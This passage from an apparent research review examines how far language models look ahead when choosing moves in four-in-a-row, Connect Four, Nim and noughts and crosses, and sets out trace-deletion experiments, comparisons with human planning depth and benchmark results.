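They also replaced the valuation formula, which came from research on people, with a more general one that counts every mix of pieces in each line of four squares. The myopic rule still fitted better for every model. But γ was no longer near zero for three of them. It was 0.21 and 0.23 for two, and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. A player with a γ of 0.44 would favour B in the example, so how myopic a model seems depends partly on the valuation formula.

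Another difficulty is that the trees are uneven. In the 140 traces transcribed by hand, the models considered 800 candidate moves but only 186 replies, so at least three quarters of the candidates had no written reply. Suppose moves A and B both look worth 5 and would both fall to 3 after the best reply, but the trace mentions only the reply to A. The full-tree rule then compares 3 with 5 and favours B, although the moves are equally good. If models examine their favourite moves most closely, this uneven detail would count against the full-tree rule even when look-ahead had guided the choice. The formula weights threats differently depending on whose turn it is, which may correct some of the imbalance. The test with artificial moves would not reveal the problem, because those moves follow the rules exactly.

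### Deleting parts of the reasoning

To find out which parts of a trace affect the move, Chen and colleagues deleted paragraphs from three models' traces and had each model answer again from what was left. Claude Opus 4.7 first labelled each paragraph by the candidate move it discussed and how far ahead it looked. The researchers always deleted the paragraphs that announced the final decision, since the model could otherwise just repeat them. The table shows how often each model changed its move.

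| Also deleted | From the discussion of the chosen move | From the longest discussion of a rejected move |
|---|---|---|
| The whole discussion | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| All but paragraphs that mention only the model's own next move | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| As above, but also keeping paragraphs that mention only the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

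Deleting only the final decision changed at most 2.1 per cent of moves. Deleting the whole discussion of the chosen move had a large effect, but restoring the paragraphs about the move itself removed most of that effect. Adding the opponent's replies made little further difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that the shallow evaluation of each move drives the choice.

This experiment does not depend on the valuation formula, but the restored paragraphs may contain the result of the deeper search. If a model works through three replies and then writes that (1,4) looks strongest, that sentence mentions only the model's next move. Deleting the replies would then have little effect, even if they led the model to that move. Restoring a paragraph also puts the name of the move back in the trace, which may be enough to make the model choose it.

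A stricter test would edit the deeper paragraphs, deleting every verdict on the chosen move and rewriting one line of play so that the opponent's reply wins the game. A model that uses its written look-ahead should then switch to another move. If it can correctly say who wins in that line but still doesn't switch, the case that it chooses myopically would be much stronger.

Even after the whole discussion of the chosen move was removed, the models made the same move in 40 to 68 per cent of cases. They may have relied on the opening paragraphs, which describe the board and its threats, or worked the move out again from the position.

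#### Can look-ahead happen outside the trace?

A model may compute more than it writes. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines the internal activity of a chess network that writes no reasoning. In one position, the network sacrifices a knight to force checkmate two moves later. Features representing the rook's later attack are already active while the network chooses the sacrifice. A language model could in principle do something similar, and its search tree would then understate its look-ahead.

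However, good moves do not prove that a model is looking ahead internally. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used reinforcement learning to train three small language models on noughts and crosses, with minimax supplying the correct moves. The best model chose an optimal move about three quarters of the time. Its internal activity mainly reflected whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed, and only weakly reflected whether a player had to block or could force a win. The models chose matching moves on rotated or mirrored boards only slightly more than half the time, which would be surprising if they were working out the consequences of their moves.

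A model's move can also differ from its written plan. In an example from *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), a chess model discusses its king and rooks and then moves a pawn. The four-in-a-row traces would allow a better test of whether models keep to their plans. If a model writes in its trace how it would respond to a particular move and the opponent then plays that move, researchers could compare the planned response with the actual one.

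### How deep do people look?

Chen and colleagues contrast the models' 1.78 plies with the 4 to 6 plies that *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) estimated for people in the same game. The two figures measure different things, because the models' figure comes from what they wrote, while the human figure comes from a program that searches ahead and evaluates boards, fitted to each person's moves.

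Van Opheusden and colleagues note that their figure is higher than what participants reported. Their program often keeps searching after it has settled on a move, and when they made it stop earlier, the estimates fell. For a fairer comparison, researchers could fit the same program to the language models' moves and ignore the traces.

Humans and language models also differ less in what makes a player good than Chen and colleagues suggest. They write that deep search is the main source of human expertise. Over five sessions, van Opheusden's participants improved by 90 Elo points, of which the researchers attribute 36 to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. Considering more candidate moves may help a language model in much the same way as fewer lapses help people, by making it less likely to miss a square it needs to block.

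People who are new to a game also normally make shallow choices. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied more than 1,000 people and 121 board games, nearly all new to the participants, in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*. A program that looks only one step ahead described their play well and used about 500 times fewer board evaluations than a version designed to resemble experts. If the language models' training data included little about four-in-a-row, beginners are the more natural comparison.

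Looking only a short way ahead may even be sensible. One explanation Chen and colleagues suggest is that models predict distant positions poorly. A player who often loses track of the board after three imagined moves should give little weight to the positions she imagines beyond that point. Her choice could then be sequentially rational given her beliefs, even though a better player would choose differently.

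### Choosing one step at a time

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that step-by-step reasoning is a poor substitute for planning in any long task. They treat it as a greedy policy, which always takes the action with the best immediate score. In their main tests, older models such as Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o answered questions by following links through a database of facts. They identified traps (first steps that score well but lead away from the best path) and compared four ways of choosing steps.

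| Method | Took the trap at the first step | Recovered after a first mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Best immediate score | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search: keep several paths with the best scores so far | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Look-ahead: simulate short continuations | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE: also pass the results back and replan after each step | 17.8% | 29.7% |

Considering more moves was associated with winning in four-in-a-row, but keeping more paths did not help models avoid the traps. This may be because the tasks differ. In four-in-a-row, a threat is often visible on the board, so checking more squares helps a player. A trap looks good until later, so scoring more options in the same short-sighted way does not reveal it.

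Wang and colleagues also prove that a greedy policy can do arbitrarily badly. Whenever action a scores higher than action b, there is a possible problem in which a leads to no reward and b leads to a reward as large as one likes. But the proof allows scores that don't reflect what follows. If each score already includes the value of the best continuation, taking the highest one at every step is optimal. The seller with three offers does this when she compares the first offer with 62.5, the value of continuing.

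Researchers therefore have to measure whether a language model's scores take later steps into account. *Non-myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning* (2024) tried this on maths problems by comparing the steps a model took with steps chosen for their effect on the whole solution. On one set of school problems, it classified 76.5 per cent of the wrong solutions as myopic, or short-sighted, but also 57.3 per cent of the correct ones. Short-sighted steps were thus more common in wrong solutions, but often didn't prevent the model from reaching the correct answer.

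Training may also teach agents to consider later consequences when choosing their next action. Wang and colleagues report that a standard agent succeeded in 61.3 per cent of ALFWorld's simulated household tasks, and the same agent with FLARE succeeded in 77.8 per cent. An agent that was trained by reinforcement learning and reasoned before acting reached 77.4 per cent without FLARE's explicit search.

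### Newer models and perfect play

Chen's method requires full reasoning traces, which many leading models do not provide. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, instead judged newer models by their moves. Their testing platform, PlyBench, compares the models' moves with the best possible ones where a program can calculate them.

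GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 played noughts and crosses almost perfectly, although GLM-5.2 lost 9 of 100 games to a perfect opponent. All three played optimally in Nim, where players take objects from piles. In Connect Four, each won all ten games against random moves but lost all ten against a program that chooses moves by simulating many random continuations. They lasted 10.3 moves on average, whereas with perfect play each side makes at least 20.

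With ten games per model, a true win rate as high as 28 per cent remains possible, but the models clearly played far from perfectly. The results are consistent with shallow look-ahead, but a model could also lose because it misreads the board. Examining the lost games would help distinguish these causes. A model needs to foresee only the opponent's next move to know it must block three in a row, but it may need to look several moves further to avoid facing two simultaneous threats.

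The success in Nim is not clear evidence of look-ahead either, because a formula gives the best move. The starting piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7, written in binary, have an even number of ones in every column, so the first player loses against perfect play. A player who knows the formula can restore this pattern on most turns without considering the opponent's replies.

Rada and Lisý also tested whether models relied on memorised positions by disguising noughts and crosses. In one version, players take turns claiming the numbers 6 to 14, and the first to hold three that add up to 30 wins. Only about a quarter of the reasoning summaries from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a smaller model, mentioned noughts and crosses, but 99.1 per cent of its moves were optimal. Memory of familiar boards is therefore unlikely to explain all of its good play. Two other small models played noticeably worse in this version.

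An experimenter could measure how far a model looks ahead, whether or not its trace shows this, by using pairs of four-in-a-row positions that a program has solved. The same move would look best at first sight in both positions, but in one of them it would lose after two, four or six more plies. A model that chooses by appearance would make that move in both. If a model avoided the losing move at two and four plies but not at six, its look-ahead probably ends between four and six plies.
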